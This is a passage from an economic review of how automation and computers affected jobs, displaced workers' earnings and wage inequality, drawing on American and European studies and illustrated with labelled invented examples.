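In both cases, tradable industries gained about three million jobs after substitution, and local services gained far more. Most of the new jobs that technology created were therefore in industries that hardly used it. In the first case, each job created by cheaper products came with another 1.83 jobs in local services, close to Enrico Moretti's earlier estimate of 1.6 local jobs for each new tradable job in American cities.

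### Who receives the profits

Suppose an insurer replaces clerks who cost $1 million a year with software that costs $400,000, and its owners keep the $600,000 saved. If the owners live nearby and spend the money on builders and restaurants, the region regains some of the lost jobs. If they live on another continent, any jobs their spending creates will probably be there.

Some profits stay in a region and some leave it, so neither column of the table is realistic. Gregory and colleagues prefer the first column because they think it is too extreme to assume, as the second does, that no profits return to Europe. The plausible range in the first column is entirely positive, but the range in the second includes zero. If most profits left Europe, the evidence would be too weak to show that job creation kept pace with job losses.

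The fall in the labour share makes this more important. When automation moves income from wages to profits, the number of replacement jobs depends more on what firms' owners do with those profits.

### How much to trust the European total

The finding of a net gain in jobs is more reliable than the estimates of its size. Employment in these countries grew by about 23 million over the period, so the higher estimate would mean that technology accounted for most of the growth. The estimate has also changed a lot between versions of the study. *Digitalisation Boosts Labour Demand in Europe*, a press release from the German research institute ZEW about an earlier version, gives an increase in labour demand of at most 11.6 million jobs. The 2019 version gives 61 million on the same assumption about profits. The journal version, *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (2022), again finds strong displacement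 and a net gain in employment that depends on who benefits from the technology.

The result is particularly sensitive to σ. One alternative estimate is 0.52, about a third of the preferred figure. At that value, cheaper products would replace only about half the jobs lost to substitution. By the formula above, the net increase in labour demand would be about 6.5 million jobs instead of 61 million, even if all profits stayed in the region. The economists note that this estimate rests on a weaker instrument. They consider their conclusions robust to other estimates, and the net effect does stay positive at 0.52, though it is much smaller.

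Gregory and colleagues also did not observe how many computers each region used. They represented technology by a steady trend, in which employment in routine occupations grew 2.8 per cent a year more slowly than in others. As in the earlier study by Goos and colleagues, this trend could also reflect other causes, such as firms moving routine work abroad. The trend implies that the relative cost of computers for routine tasks fell by about 24 per cent a year. The prices of personal computers and servers actually fell by 25 per cent a year, which supports interpreting the trend as the effect of technology, but the margin of error around the 24 per cent is wide enough to include no fall at all.

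The model predicts to some extent which regions gained jobs, but it seems to exaggerate the differences between them. Where it predicted that the share of people in work would rise by one percentage point more than elsewhere, the actual difference was between 0.3 and 0.46 points.

*Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review of studies from several decades, also found no evidence that information technology had replaced more jobs than it created. It found that the new jobs were of a different kind, because the technology mostly replaced low-skilled and routine work.

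### Why adopting firms can grow while their industry shrinks

Many firms that adopt computers grow. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025), in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, studied Finnish manufacturers that received government subsidies for new technology. These firms invested more than similar firms without subsidies and then employed more people, with no change in the mix of skills. They mostly used the equipment to make new kinds of products rather than to make the same products with fewer workers.

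*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis and co-authors, 2021) examines an American tax break that let firms deduct the cost of new equipment sooner. The tax break was worth more in industries that buy long-lasting equipment, so the paper compares factories in those industries with factories elsewhere. The factories that benefited more invested more and hired more people, but their average pay did not rise.

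Autor and colleagues describe both studies as prominent exceptions, because in many other settings firms and industries that adopted new technology paid a smaller share of their income to workers. A firm can hire more people even as that share falls, so the two findings are compatible. Both studies cover manufacturers, so they provide less evidence about office software.

Growth at adopting firms can also come at the expense of their competitors. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people, and each worker makes 10 units. One firm installs software that raises this to 12.5 units, cuts its price and wins customers from the other:

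| | Units sold, before | Units sold, after | Jobs, before | Jobs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with software | 1,000 | 1,500 | 100 | 120 |
| Competitor | 1,000 | 600 | 100 | 60 |
| Industry | 2,000 | 2,100 | 200 | 180 |

The firm with software has 20 per cent more workers, but the industry has 10 per cent fewer. A study that compared the firm with its competitor would make the software look even better, because the competitor lost workers. The first firm would have had to sell 1,750 units for the industry to keep all 200 jobs.

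French firms that adopted industrial robots gained workers, but employment in their industries fell because competitors without robots struggled, according to Dhondt, Zierahn-Weilage and Aldaz Odriozola (2025) in *Technology, Globalisation and Migration*. Firms that automate also tend to be larger and more productive to begin with, so part of their later growth may not have come from the technology.

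Job losses in one industry do not necessarily reduce total national employment either, because other industries may hire more people. Dhondt and colleagues report that in Germany new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. A wider study of technological progress found that job losses in the industries making the advances were offset partly by gains in the industries that bought their products. For example, technology that makes steel cheaper can eliminate steelworkers' jobs while helping carmakers expand.

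### Bank tellers before and after 2010

The best-known example of demand making up for automation is the American bank teller. Banks installed cash machines widely in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, found that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 per cent a year from 2000, considerably faster than the labour force. Bessen argues that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more.

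An invented bank shows how this works:

| | Branches | Tellers per branch | Total tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cash machines | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Cash machines, same number of branches | 100 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Cash machines, more branches | 170 | 12 | 2,040 |
| Online banking, fewer branches | 110 | 10 | 1,100 |

With 12 tellers in each branch instead of 20, the bank needs about 167 branches to employ as many tellers as before. It ends up with slightly more than that, so the total number of teller jobs rises even though each branch has fewer.

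The last row resembles what happened later. The number of American tellers fell after 2010, and by the early 2020s it was down by roughly a third. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but as customers moved to banking websites and phone apps, they visited branches less often, and banks closed many of them.

Bessen would not count all of this decline as automation, because he distinguishes automation from self-service technology, such as airline ticket kiosks, which transfers work from employees to customers. Someone who pays a bill on a phone is doing part of what a teller used to do. This distinction helps explain how teller jobs disappeared, though it makes little difference to the tellers themselves.

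Demand can therefore make up for jobs lost to automation for years and then stop. A study of tellers that ended in 2010 would have missed the decline. The European estimates also end in 2010, so they can't show whether the gains from cheaper products and local spending lasted.

### Growth in occupations that use computers

Bessen argues that the early history of bank tellers was typical. He followed detailed American occupations from 1980 to 2013 and compared their growth with the share of their workers who used computers. Occupations that used computers more grew faster, including routine and middle-paid ones. If computer use caused all of this difference, employment in an occupation with average computer use grew about 1.7 per cent a year faster than it would have without computers, which would make the occupation about 18 per cent larger after ten years.

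But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers a lot. For example, designers used to send page layouts to typesetters, who prepared them for printing and sent them back for corrections. Desktop publishing software let designers do the typesetters' work themselves. The number of graphic designers grew and the number of typesetters fell. Job losses can therefore fall on people who use computers less.

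After allowing for these losses, Bessen found that computer use was associated with employment growth of only 0.45 per cent a year, or less than 5 per cent over a decade. Well-paid occupations grew while low-paid ones shrank, so many workers would have needed new skills to move into the growing occupations. Autor and Dorn found instead that low-paid service work grew in regions with many routine jobs, but their study also captured workers moving into local services, whereas Bessen estimated the change associated with computer use within industries.

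Bessen's results fit a longer history in which machines usually took over only part of an occupation's work. He found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation by 2010. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because people no longer wanted the service. But an occupation can lose most of its workers without disappearing, so this is weak evidence that automation did little harm.

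His estimates are also less reliable than those from Norwegian broadband. Employers may have bought computers for occupations that were already growing, in which case the computers did not cause all the extra growth. And he measured competition only between workers in the same industry, so he could miss jobs lost in one industry because of computers used in another. When people book holidays on a website, for example, travel agents lose work to software that a technology company runs.

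## What happened to the workers who were displaced

A region can end up with as many jobs as before while the people who lost work there never regain their old pay. Comparisons between places and firms can't show this, so economists also use tax, census and social security records to follow the same people for years.

### How to measure the cost of losing a job

Comparing a worker's pay before and after a job loss understates the cost, because she would probably have had pay rises if she had kept the job. Economists therefore compare her with similar workers who did keep theirs:

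Loss = change in pay of similar workers who kept their jobs − change in pay of the displaced worker

Suppose a drafter earning $50,000 loses her job and earns $42,000 five years later, while similar drafters who kept their jobs now earn $55,000. Her pay has fallen by $8,000, but her loss is $13,000 when measured against what those drafters now earn.

Comparing displaced workers with those who kept their jobs is misleading if employers dismiss their weakest staff, who might have fallen behind anyway. Many studies therefore look at plant closures and mass layoffs, where strong and weak workers lose their jobs together.

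*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) provides the best-known American estimates. Men who lost a steady job in a mass layoff when unemployment was below 6 per cent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the next 20 years. When unemployment was above 8 per cent, they lost 2.8 years' worth, a doubling also highlighted in Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021). These totals discount future losses at 5 per cent a year, and are equivalent to losing about 11 and 22 per cent of previous pay each year for 20 years.

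Those estimates cover job losses from any cause, but the effect of unemployment is particularly relevant to losses caused by technology. Jaimovich and Siu found that most of the fall in American routine employment came around recessions, so many routine workers lost their jobs when the financial losses from displacement were largest.

In *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) found that Americans displaced in the Great Recession of 2007–09 earned less mainly because their hourly pay fell, and recovered slowly if at all, rather than because they worked shorter hours. Losing an employer that paid all its workers well explained only 11 per cent of the lost earnings. The economists suspect that most of the loss came from skills that were worth less elsewhere, or from losing a job that had suited the worker unusually well.

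### Skills that employers no longer want

If lost skills are the problem, displaced workers should lose more pay when their occupation has changed a lot. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, tested this with a database of nearly all US job advertisements posted online. They measured how much more often employers advertising in each occupation asked for computer and software skills in 2017 than in 2007. They then matched these changes to a national survey of displaced workers, which records earnings and occupation before and after job loss.

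Workers from the occupations whose computer requirements had grown fastest lost the most. Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the average fall in earnings after job loss. If displaced workers lost $10,000 a year on average, about $4,500 of that would be due to changing skill requirements. (The estimate does not mean that technology caused 45 per cent of the job losses. A worker whose employer went bankrupt for some other reason is also in the sample, and she may still find that her old occupation now requires software she has never used.)

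The losses came mainly from people who changed occupation. New jobs in their old occupation required skills they lacked, so they moved to lower-paying occupations where their existing skills were still useful. Braxton and Taska suggest that retraining during unemployment could therefore help.

Job advertisements show what employers ask for, which can differ from what the work requires. The period also includes the Great Recession, when employers had many applicants and could be selective. Some of the measured change may therefore reflect a weak labour market rather than new technology, and the 45 per cent figure is less certain than the finding that workers from fast-changing occupations lose more.

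German evidence supports that finding with a different measure. Ivanov (2024), in *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be*, a preliminary draft, used a large official survey that asked West Germans for their main task at work. He sorted the answers into 11 tasks and calculated how far each of 179 occupations had moved between two years:

Distance = 1 − Σ(q × q′) / √(Σq² × Σq′²)

Here q is the share of an occupation's workers who gave a particular task as their main one in the first year, q′ is the share in the second year, and Σ is the sum over the 11 tasks. The distance is 0 if the shares have not changed and 1 if the old and new tasks do not overlap. For example, if the share of an occupation's workers who mainly typed fell from 80 to 40 per cent and the share who mainly advised customers rose from 20 to 60 per cent, the distance would be 0.26.

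Ivanov measured how much each worker's occupation had changed between the year they entered it and the year before their workplace closed. Workers whose occupations had changed most lost up to 90 per cent more than similar workers whose occupations had hardly changed. Most of the extra loss came from longer unemployment and from changing occupation, and people who returned to their old occupation had no consistent extra loss. These findings are close to Braxton and Taska's, although Ivanov's measure covers much more than computer skills.

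Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) found that displacement made German workers eleven times as likely to change occupation, and that their losses depended strongly on how well their skills fitted the new job. *Regional Structural Change and the Effects of Job Loss* (Arntz, Ivanov and Pohlan, 2022) found that the cost of losing a routine manual job in Germany also depends heavily on how the local mix of work is changing.

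### When technology helps an occupation but not the people in it

*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) covers all workers in jobs affected by new technology, including those who kept their jobs, whom studies of displaced workers leave out. It links US social security earnings records to surveys that record each person's occupation, with about 2.8 million yearly observations between 1981 and 2016.

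Like Autor and colleagues, they compared the text of breakthrough patents with descriptions of occupations, but they separated helpful from harmful technology by using the language model GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine. They counted a patent as labour-saving if it resembled the routine tasks, which a machine could do alone, and as labour-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine ones. For example, a patent for processing medical savings accounts was labour-saving for insurance claims clerks, and one for estimating construction costs was labour-augmenting for architects.

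A worker's exposure to labour-saving technology is

Exposure = θ × ln(1 + Σρ)

where θ is the share of the occupation's tasks that are routine, ρ is how closely a patent resembles those tasks, and Σ adds up the breakthrough patents that firms in the worker's industry received that year. Exposure to labour-augmenting technology uses the non-routine tasks instead. The table compares highly exposed jobs (the 90th percentile) with typical ones (the median).

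| Outcome | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill for the occupation in that industry, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of people already in the job, over five years | −2.2 to −2.9% | −1.0 to −1.7% |
| Earnings of newcomers, compared with what similar existing workers had earned | No clear effect | +2.4 to +4.1% |

Labour-augmenting technology raised total spending on labour, almost entirely because employers hired more people, but the people already in those jobs earned less. Kogan and colleagues think this is because some skills are tied to an older version of a technology. An architect who is good at estimating costs by hand loses that advantage when software does it, while a newcomer who knows the software gains.

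The pattern of losses supports this explanation. Labour-augmenting technology had almost no effect on workers aged 25 to 35 or on people in the lower-paid half of their occupation and industry, but the best-paid 5 per cent lost 4.6 per cent of their earnings. These losses were mostly in white-collar and service work. Labour-saving technology, by contrast, reduced earnings by similar amounts for young and old, graduates and non-graduates, and office and factory workers.

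The average losses are small because technology severely affected only a few people. High exposure to labour-saving technology raised the chance of losing a job over five years by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17 per cent. The study counts people as having lost a job if they changed employer and their earnings did very badly. Their earnings fell by about 60 per cent on average. The extra job losses explain around half of the average effect.

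Changes in average pay do not reflect most of the losses to individual workers. Kogan and colleagues calculate that average earnings in jobs with high exposure to labour-saving technology fell by only about 0.4 per cent over five years, while the people who had held those jobs lost more than 2 per cent of their earnings. The difference is probably due to changes in who held the jobs.

The evidence is stronger for labour-saving than for labour-augmenting technology. To check that technology caused the losses, the economists repeated the analysis using only patents they could predict from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. The loss from labour-saving technology remained clear. The average loss from labour-augmenting technology was similar in size, but in the strictest version its margin of error included zero. The economists could also identify newcomers only roughly from the data.

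These figures leave out any benefit that all workers in an industry share. Kogan and colleagues estimate that considerably more new technology than usual in an industry (one standard deviation more) raised its workers' earnings by about 2.5 per cent over five years, apart from the direct effects. Someone whose own tasks were exposed could still earn more overall if the industry did well enough.

### Declining occupations in Sweden

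*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) found milder effects over a much longer period. The study followed Swedes from 1985, when they were aged 25 to 36, until 2013. It compared people who had started in an occupation that later shrank, such as typist or telephone operator, with people of similar age, sex, schooling, income and location who had not.

The economists classed an occupation as declining if American government handbooks showed that its US employment had fallen by more than 25 per cent. Swedish occupation records after 1990 were too coarse, and would have grouped typists, whose numbers fell sharply, with secretaries, whose numbers grew. The handbooks also contained forecasts from the 1980s, which let the economists allow for declines that workers could have seen coming.

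People who started in declining occupations earned 5 per cent less over the 28 years than similar people in other occupations, and spent about six months less in work. When they were compared with people in similar occupations and industries, the gaps were only 2 per cent and about two months. The results were similar for declines linked to particular technologies.

Most people had left their 1985 occupation by 2013, whether or not it was declining. On average 29 per cent were still in it, and decline reduced that share by about 11 percentage points among otherwise similar workers. Many of the moves were probably orderly, because most of the declining occupations shrank gradually.

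But the lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent of their earnings. If people could change jobs freely, the highest-paid would lose most. The best typists, for example, would be giving up the most valuable skill, while the worst could become cashiers with little loss of pay. Edin and colleagues explain that new work is hard to find. People who earn little in one occupation often have weak prospects in others too, so they take longer to find a job and are more likely to wait until they are dismissed.

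The comparison may understate the losses if former typists crowded into neighbouring occupations and held down pay there. When the economists dropped occupation groups that contained both declining and non-declining jobs, the estimated loss rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 per cent. The comparison could instead overstate the losses if workers in growing occupations gained from the same technologies, because part of the gap would then be their gain.

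### Dutch firms that automated

In *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) studied Dutch firms, which report their spending on outside automation services such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. Much of this spending comes in bursts, so the economists looked for years in which automation took up at least three times its usual share of a firm's costs.

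The study followed people who had worked for at least three years at a firm that went through a burst of automation, and compared them with similar people at firms whose burst came at least five years later. Firms that never automated would have been a poor comparison because they grew more slowly to begin with.

Over five years, workers at the automating firms lost 9 per cent of one year's earnings. A 2020 draft by Bessen and colleagues, which put the total at 10 per cent, shows how the loss built up:

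| Year | Loss, as a share of annual earnings before automation |
|---|---|
| Year of automation | 1% |
| One year later | 1.5% |
| Two years later | 2% |
| Three years later | 2.5% |
| Four years later | 3% |

By the last of these five years, 12.5 per cent of the remaining workers were leaving the firm annually, compared with 8.8 per cent in the comparison group. Daily pay hardly changed for people in work, so workers lost income mainly by spending more days without a job, about 13 extra over the whole period. By contrast, the displaced American workers whom Lachowska and colleagues studied lost income mainly through lower hourly pay. Recent hires at the automating firms lost nothing on average, perhaps because they adapted more easily or because the firms had hired them with the new technology in mind.

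The economists found no comparable losses when firms made large investments in computers. This doesn't show that office software caused no such losses, because the survey covered computers and other hardware but not software, which often takes over the work. By 2000, when the data begin, many firms were probably replacing old computers rather than computerising an office for the first time. Several of the automation services that did cause losses, such as automated customer service, are also information technology.

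Firms can also grow while some of their workers earn less. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found that Dutch firms that adopted robots employed about 4 per cent more people than similar firms. But wages were 5.4 per cent lower for workers whose tasks robots could do, and 3.4 per cent higher for their colleagues. About half or more of each difference came from the kinds of people the firms employed. In comparisons of the same workers before and after adoption, those whose tasks robots could do lost 1 per cent and their colleagues gained 1.5 per cent.

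### Why some estimates are five times as large as others

These studies use different periods and units, so the next table converts their results to average losses per year.

| Workers | Period | Average loss per year, as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| US men in mass layoffs, unemployment below 6% (Davis and von Wachter) | 20 years | about 11% |
| US men in mass layoffs, unemployment above 8% (Davis and von Wachter) | 20 years | about 22% |
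| US workers highly exposed to labour-saving technology (Kogan and colleagues) | 5 years | 2.2–2.9% |
| Swedes in declining occupations (Edin and colleagues) | 28 years | 2–5% |
| Lowest-paid third of those Swedes (Edin and colleagues) | 28 years | 8–11% |
| Dutch workers at automating firms (Bessen and colleagues) | 5 years | about 1.8% |

The gap arises mainly because the studies average over different groups. Everyone in the mass-layoff studies lost a job, but most people in the other studies did not. Suppose 100 people work in an office that automates, and ten of them lose their jobs and then earn 30 per cent less. If nobody else is affected, a study of the whole office would correctly report an average loss of 3 per cent, while a study of only those ten would correctly report 30 per cent.

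How displaced workers fare also depends on how quickly jobs disappear. An early version of the Dutch study, *Automatic Reaction*, notes that automation was more gradual than a mass layoff and displaced far fewer people. Gradual change gives workers time to find another job before they lose the old one, and it avoids having hundreds of people with the same skills start looking for local work in the same week. Even in Sweden, the yearly losses were larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s.

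Welfare systems probably explain less than one might expect. Sweden spends heavily on retraining and its unions have generally supported new technology, which may have helped people move. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though with less precise data. Benefits cannot reduce the losses in the table, because the figures cover only earnings from work. Benefits do add to household income, but in the 2020 Dutch draft they replaced only about 15 per cent of the lost wages.

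Retirement makes some losses harder to interpret, because a person with no earnings at 62 may have retired on a good pension or may have given up looking for work. Among Swedes who were 37 to 48 in 1985, earlier retirement accounted for about half of the working time they lost. In the Netherlands, automation raised the share of workers in early retirement by 0.3 percentage points after five years, from a base of 1.7 per cent.

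### How the total can hold up while displaced workers lose

New jobs can replace every lost job even if few displaced workers get one. Take an invented economy in which 400 office jobs disappear over 20 years and 400 jobs appear in other work:

| What happened to the 400 office jobs | Jobs | Who filled the 400 new jobs | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker retired and the employer hired nobody | 250 | Young people starting work | 270 |
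| The worker moved to other work at similar pay | 90 | Office workers who moved at similar pay | 90 |
| The worker lost the job and took lower-paid work | 40 | Office workers who took a pay cut | 40 |
| The worker lost the job and stopped working | 20 | | |

Employment is unchanged, and average pay could even rise if the young people's jobs are good ones. Sixty people are still worse off.

Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching, which eliminated many American telephone operators' jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), compared cities that changed over at different times. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those who reached it before, because clerical and service work grew enough to replace the lost operator jobs. But ten years after the change, women who had been operators when it happened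 were more likely than similar women to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work.

The next generation does not always do so well. *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2017) found that the decline in Americans' likelihood of holding routine jobs from the late 1970s onwards was concentrated in a few groups, mainly less educated men in factory-type work and women with a middle level of education in office work. The same groups account for much of the rise in the number of people without a job or working in low-paid manual services such as cleaning and care.

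Cortes and colleagues compared people of the same age, sex and schooling in different years, rather than following individuals. Their results therefore include people who never got a routine job in the first place. A man whose father went into a factory, but who went into casual cleaning work himself after leaving school in 2005, would not appear in any study of displaced workers.

Technology may explain only part of the fall in routine work and the accompanying rise in low-paid service work and joblessness. In Cortes and colleagues' model of the labour market, advances in automation alone produced a fairly small share of these changes.

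## How pay changed as the mix of jobs changed

Many workers who lost routine jobs took pay cuts, but average pay in the United States still rose. Average pay can rise because the economy adds well-paid jobs and loses low-paid ones, or because pay rises within existing jobs. Technology can affect both the mix of jobs and the pay within them, but so can unions, minimum wages and unemployment.

### Splitting a change in average pay

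Take an invented economy with only clerks and care workers:

| | Share of jobs, start | Hourly pay, start | Share of jobs, end | Hourly pay, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 60% | $20 | 40% | $23 |
| Care workers | 40% | $12 | 60% | $13 |
| Average pay | | $16.80 | | $17.00 |

Clerks' pay rose by 15 per cent and care workers' by 8 per cent, but average pay rose by only 1 per cent. Economists split such a change into two parts:

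Change in average pay = Σ (change in share × average pay) + Σ (average share × change in pay)

Σ is the sum over occupations, and each average on the right is the midpoint of the start and end figures. A fifth of all jobs moved from work paying $21.50 to work paying $12.50, so the changing mix reduced average pay by $1.80. Higher pay within the two occupations added $2.00, so average pay rose by 20 cents.

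In the United States, the changing mix of jobs added about 1 per cent to average hourly pay each decade between 1980 and 2018, and pay growth within occupation groups added about 4.5 per cent. These figures come from applying the formula above to pay and employment data for 12 broad occupation groups in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025). The next table combines the 12 groups into five.

| Occupations | Change in share of employment, 1980–2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Pay growth per decade |
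|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, managers and technicians | +11.6 points | $20.70 | 7–9% |
| Cleaning, security, health support and personal services | +4.4 points | $10.20 | 3–5% |
| Production | −8.1 points | $15.60 | 0% |
| Clerical | −3.7 points | $13.90 | 4% |
| Sales, construction, transport, farming and mining | −4.3 points | $15.20 | 0–8% |

*Pay is adjusted for inflation.*

Most of the jobs that grew paid more than those that shrank. Professional, managerial and technical work accounted for almost three-quarters of the gains in share of employment. The rest went to service jobs that had paid about a third less than production work and a quarter less than clerical work. These service jobs were the growing jobs most open to people without a degree.

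The split doesn't show what caused either part. If software replaces clerks and many of them look for care work, the extra competition may hold down care workers' pay. That effect would appear as a change within care work, even though it began with the loss of clerical jobs.

### Automation and the pay of 500 groups of workers

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing groups of people instead of occupations, because a group's average pay includes whatever its members earn after they change jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo did this in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). Autor reproduces their main results in *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 2)* (2026) and raises some doubts about them.

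They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they came from abroad. They then estimated how much of each group's work machines and software had taken over:

Task displacement = Σ ω × (r/R) × a

where Σ means adding up over industries and, for each industry,

- ω is the share of the group's total pay that it earned there in 1980;
- r is the share of the group's pay in that industry that came from routine jobs, and R is the same share for all the industry's workers;
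- a is the percentage fall in the industry's labour share that automation caused.

A group of workers might earn half its pay in car manufacturing, with routine jobs providing 60 per cent of that pay, compared with 40 per cent for all car workers. If automation cut the car industry's labour share by 20 per cent and the group's other industries did not automate, the group's displacement would be 0.5 × (60/40) × 20, or 15 per cent.

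Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much of the fall automation caused, using each industry's adoption of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. Together these accounted for 45 per cent of the differences between industries in how their labour shares changed, while offshoring accounted for only 2 per cent. The link with automation also held when they allowed for profit margins, the dominance of large firms, imports and union membership. This partly answers the worry that their earlier national accounts work mistook market power for automation.

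Between 1980 and 2016, real wage growth was about 15 per cent lower for groups of workers with ten percentage points more displacement. Real wages fell by 12 per cent for the most displaced fifth of workers and rose by about 26 per cent for the least exposed groups. Displacement was much higher among people without a college degree, some of whom earned less in real terms in 2016 than similar people had in 1980. Displacement also reduced men's pay more than women's. Real wages had grown by about 50 per cent in all these groups between 1950 and 1980, so the most displaced groups had not already been falling behind.

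Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 came from the falling relative pay of groups that did routine work in industries that were automating quickly. They compared average pay across 500 groups of workers defined by sex, education, age, race and origin, so the estimate excludes pay differences within each group.

They also used a model of the whole economy to allow for displaced workers competing for other people's jobs. Without this competition, automation would have narrowed the pay gap between men and women by 6 per cent, but the gap narrowed by only 2 per cent because displaced men moved into work that women had done. In the model, automation affected the distribution of pay much more than its average level. It explains 80 per cent of the growth in the pay advantage of college graduates, but it raised average real wages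 by 5.2 per cent, compared with an actual rise of 29 per cent, two-thirds of which came from a better-educated workforce. Automation raised productivity by just 3.4 per cent over 36 years, because it affected tasks worth about 10 per cent of the economy and cut their cost by about 30 per cent.

The model fails to explain much of the pay growth among highly educated workers at the top. Autor also asks whether such narrow groups can differ so much in the work they do best, and whether the theory fits the data "too well". He adds that many of the groups that did badly are much smaller than they used to be, which could exaggerate their losses. If the most capable people who would once have left school early now go to college, the average pay of early leavers falls even if nobody earns less.

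### Pay gaps that occupation counts do not explain

Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013) rejected the claim that changes in the mix of occupations explain wage inequality in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*. They were answering earlier studies that linked routine work to pay, and much of their case concerns timing. Middle-paid occupations in the United States had been shrinking since at least 1950, but wage inequality began to rise only at the end of the 1970s. The gap between middle and low pay then widened quickly until about 1987 and narrowed afterwards, while middle-paid occupations continued to decline steadily.

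Low-paid services fit the theory badly too. Service occupations other than public safety made up less than 13 per cent of employment in 2007, only 2.1 percentage points more than in 1979. Their pay and share of employment also did not rise together, though they should have if rising demand had driven the growth in these jobs. Nearly all their pay growth between 1980 and 2005 came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and their pay fell in the 2000s, when their share grew.

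Mishel and colleagues found little or no connection, in any decade, between changes in an occupation's share of employment and changes in its pay. A large and growing part of the rise in inequality also occurred within detailed occupations, and shifts in employment between occupations cannot explain that part.

Their own explanation, set out elsewhere, gives technology no important role. The Economic Policy Institute, which co-published the paper, blames policy for holding down low and middle pay. Its *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* recommends a higher minimum wage, stronger rights to join a union and full employment.

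Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) answer part of this critique. They measure the tasks that workers lost instead of the size of their occupations, and find that displacement since 1980 was associated with weak wage growth after 1980 but not before. But they compare only 1980 with 2016, so they can't explain the timing of changes between those years. Mishel and colleagues cite David Howell's point that inequality rose most between 1979 and 1982, before personal computers had changed most workplaces.

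The later timing also favours an explanation based on bargaining power. In *The Chart that Explains Work in America*, Garcia and Glasner (2026) found that wage inequality rose sharply only in two long periods of mostly high unemployment, from 1982 to 1996 and from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s. During the information technology boom of the late 1990s, pay rose at all levels. If computers alone determined how fast inequality rose, it should have risen especially fast in those years. Unemployment affects when workers lose pay, but automation may still help determine which workers do.

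### Why pay and employment can move in opposite directions

Autor and Thompson offer another possible explanation for why an occupation's growth isn't linked to its pay. They argue that the effect of automation depends on whether it takes over the occupation's simple tasks or its expert ones, which require scarce knowledge or training. In their theory, each worker has to do all the tasks that remain in the job. Experts can do both kinds of task, but other workers can do only the simple ones.

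When software automates an occupation's simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. When it automates the expert tasks, almost anyone can do the rest, so more people enter the occupation and pay falls.

Computers took over a lot of routine work from accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Software did the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping but left them problems that required training. It did the inventory clerks' price calculations and stock records, leaving them mainly to count, weigh and shelve goods.

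| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 per cent while their numbers rose by 175 per cent. The two occupations together gained about 430,000 jobs, and their combined average pay rose by about $1.50 an hour. By the earlier formula, pay changes within the occupations raised the average by about $2.20, and the changing mix of jobs lowered it by about 70 cents.

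In 1980 inventory clerks were the better paid of the two occupations, so whether jobs seem to have moved into better-paid work depends on which year's pay a study uses to rank occupations.

To test the theory more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 American occupations from 1977 and 2018. They used software to match tasks across the two sets and find which had disappeared and which were new. They then scored each task's expertise by its wording, giving high scores to uncommon words specific to a field. Dispatchers, for example, lost the expert task of rerouting telegraph circuits, and proofreaders lost the simple task of placing a proof beside its original.

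The table shows how two kinds of change over a decade affected an occupation's pay and employment, compared with other occupations.

| Change in the occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise score higher by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5% |
| 10% more tasks, same expertise | +3.3% | +14% |

*Percentages are approximate.*

Pay and employment therefore move together when an occupation gains tasks, but in opposite directions when its work comes to require more or less expertise. Because both kinds of change happen at once, there is no reason to expect a simple link between employment growth and pay across all occupations. This answers one of Mishel and colleagues' objections, but it doesn't show that technology caused the overall rise in inequality.

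The theory explains the growth in inventory work better than the decline in accounting work, because losing simple tasks doesn't disqualify anyone who could already do the difficult ones. Firms may have needed fewer accounting clerks because each could handle more accounts, which Autor and Thompson accept as plausible. Telephone operators and three kinds of machine operator also contradict the theory, because their employment collapsed without leaving many simpler jobs.

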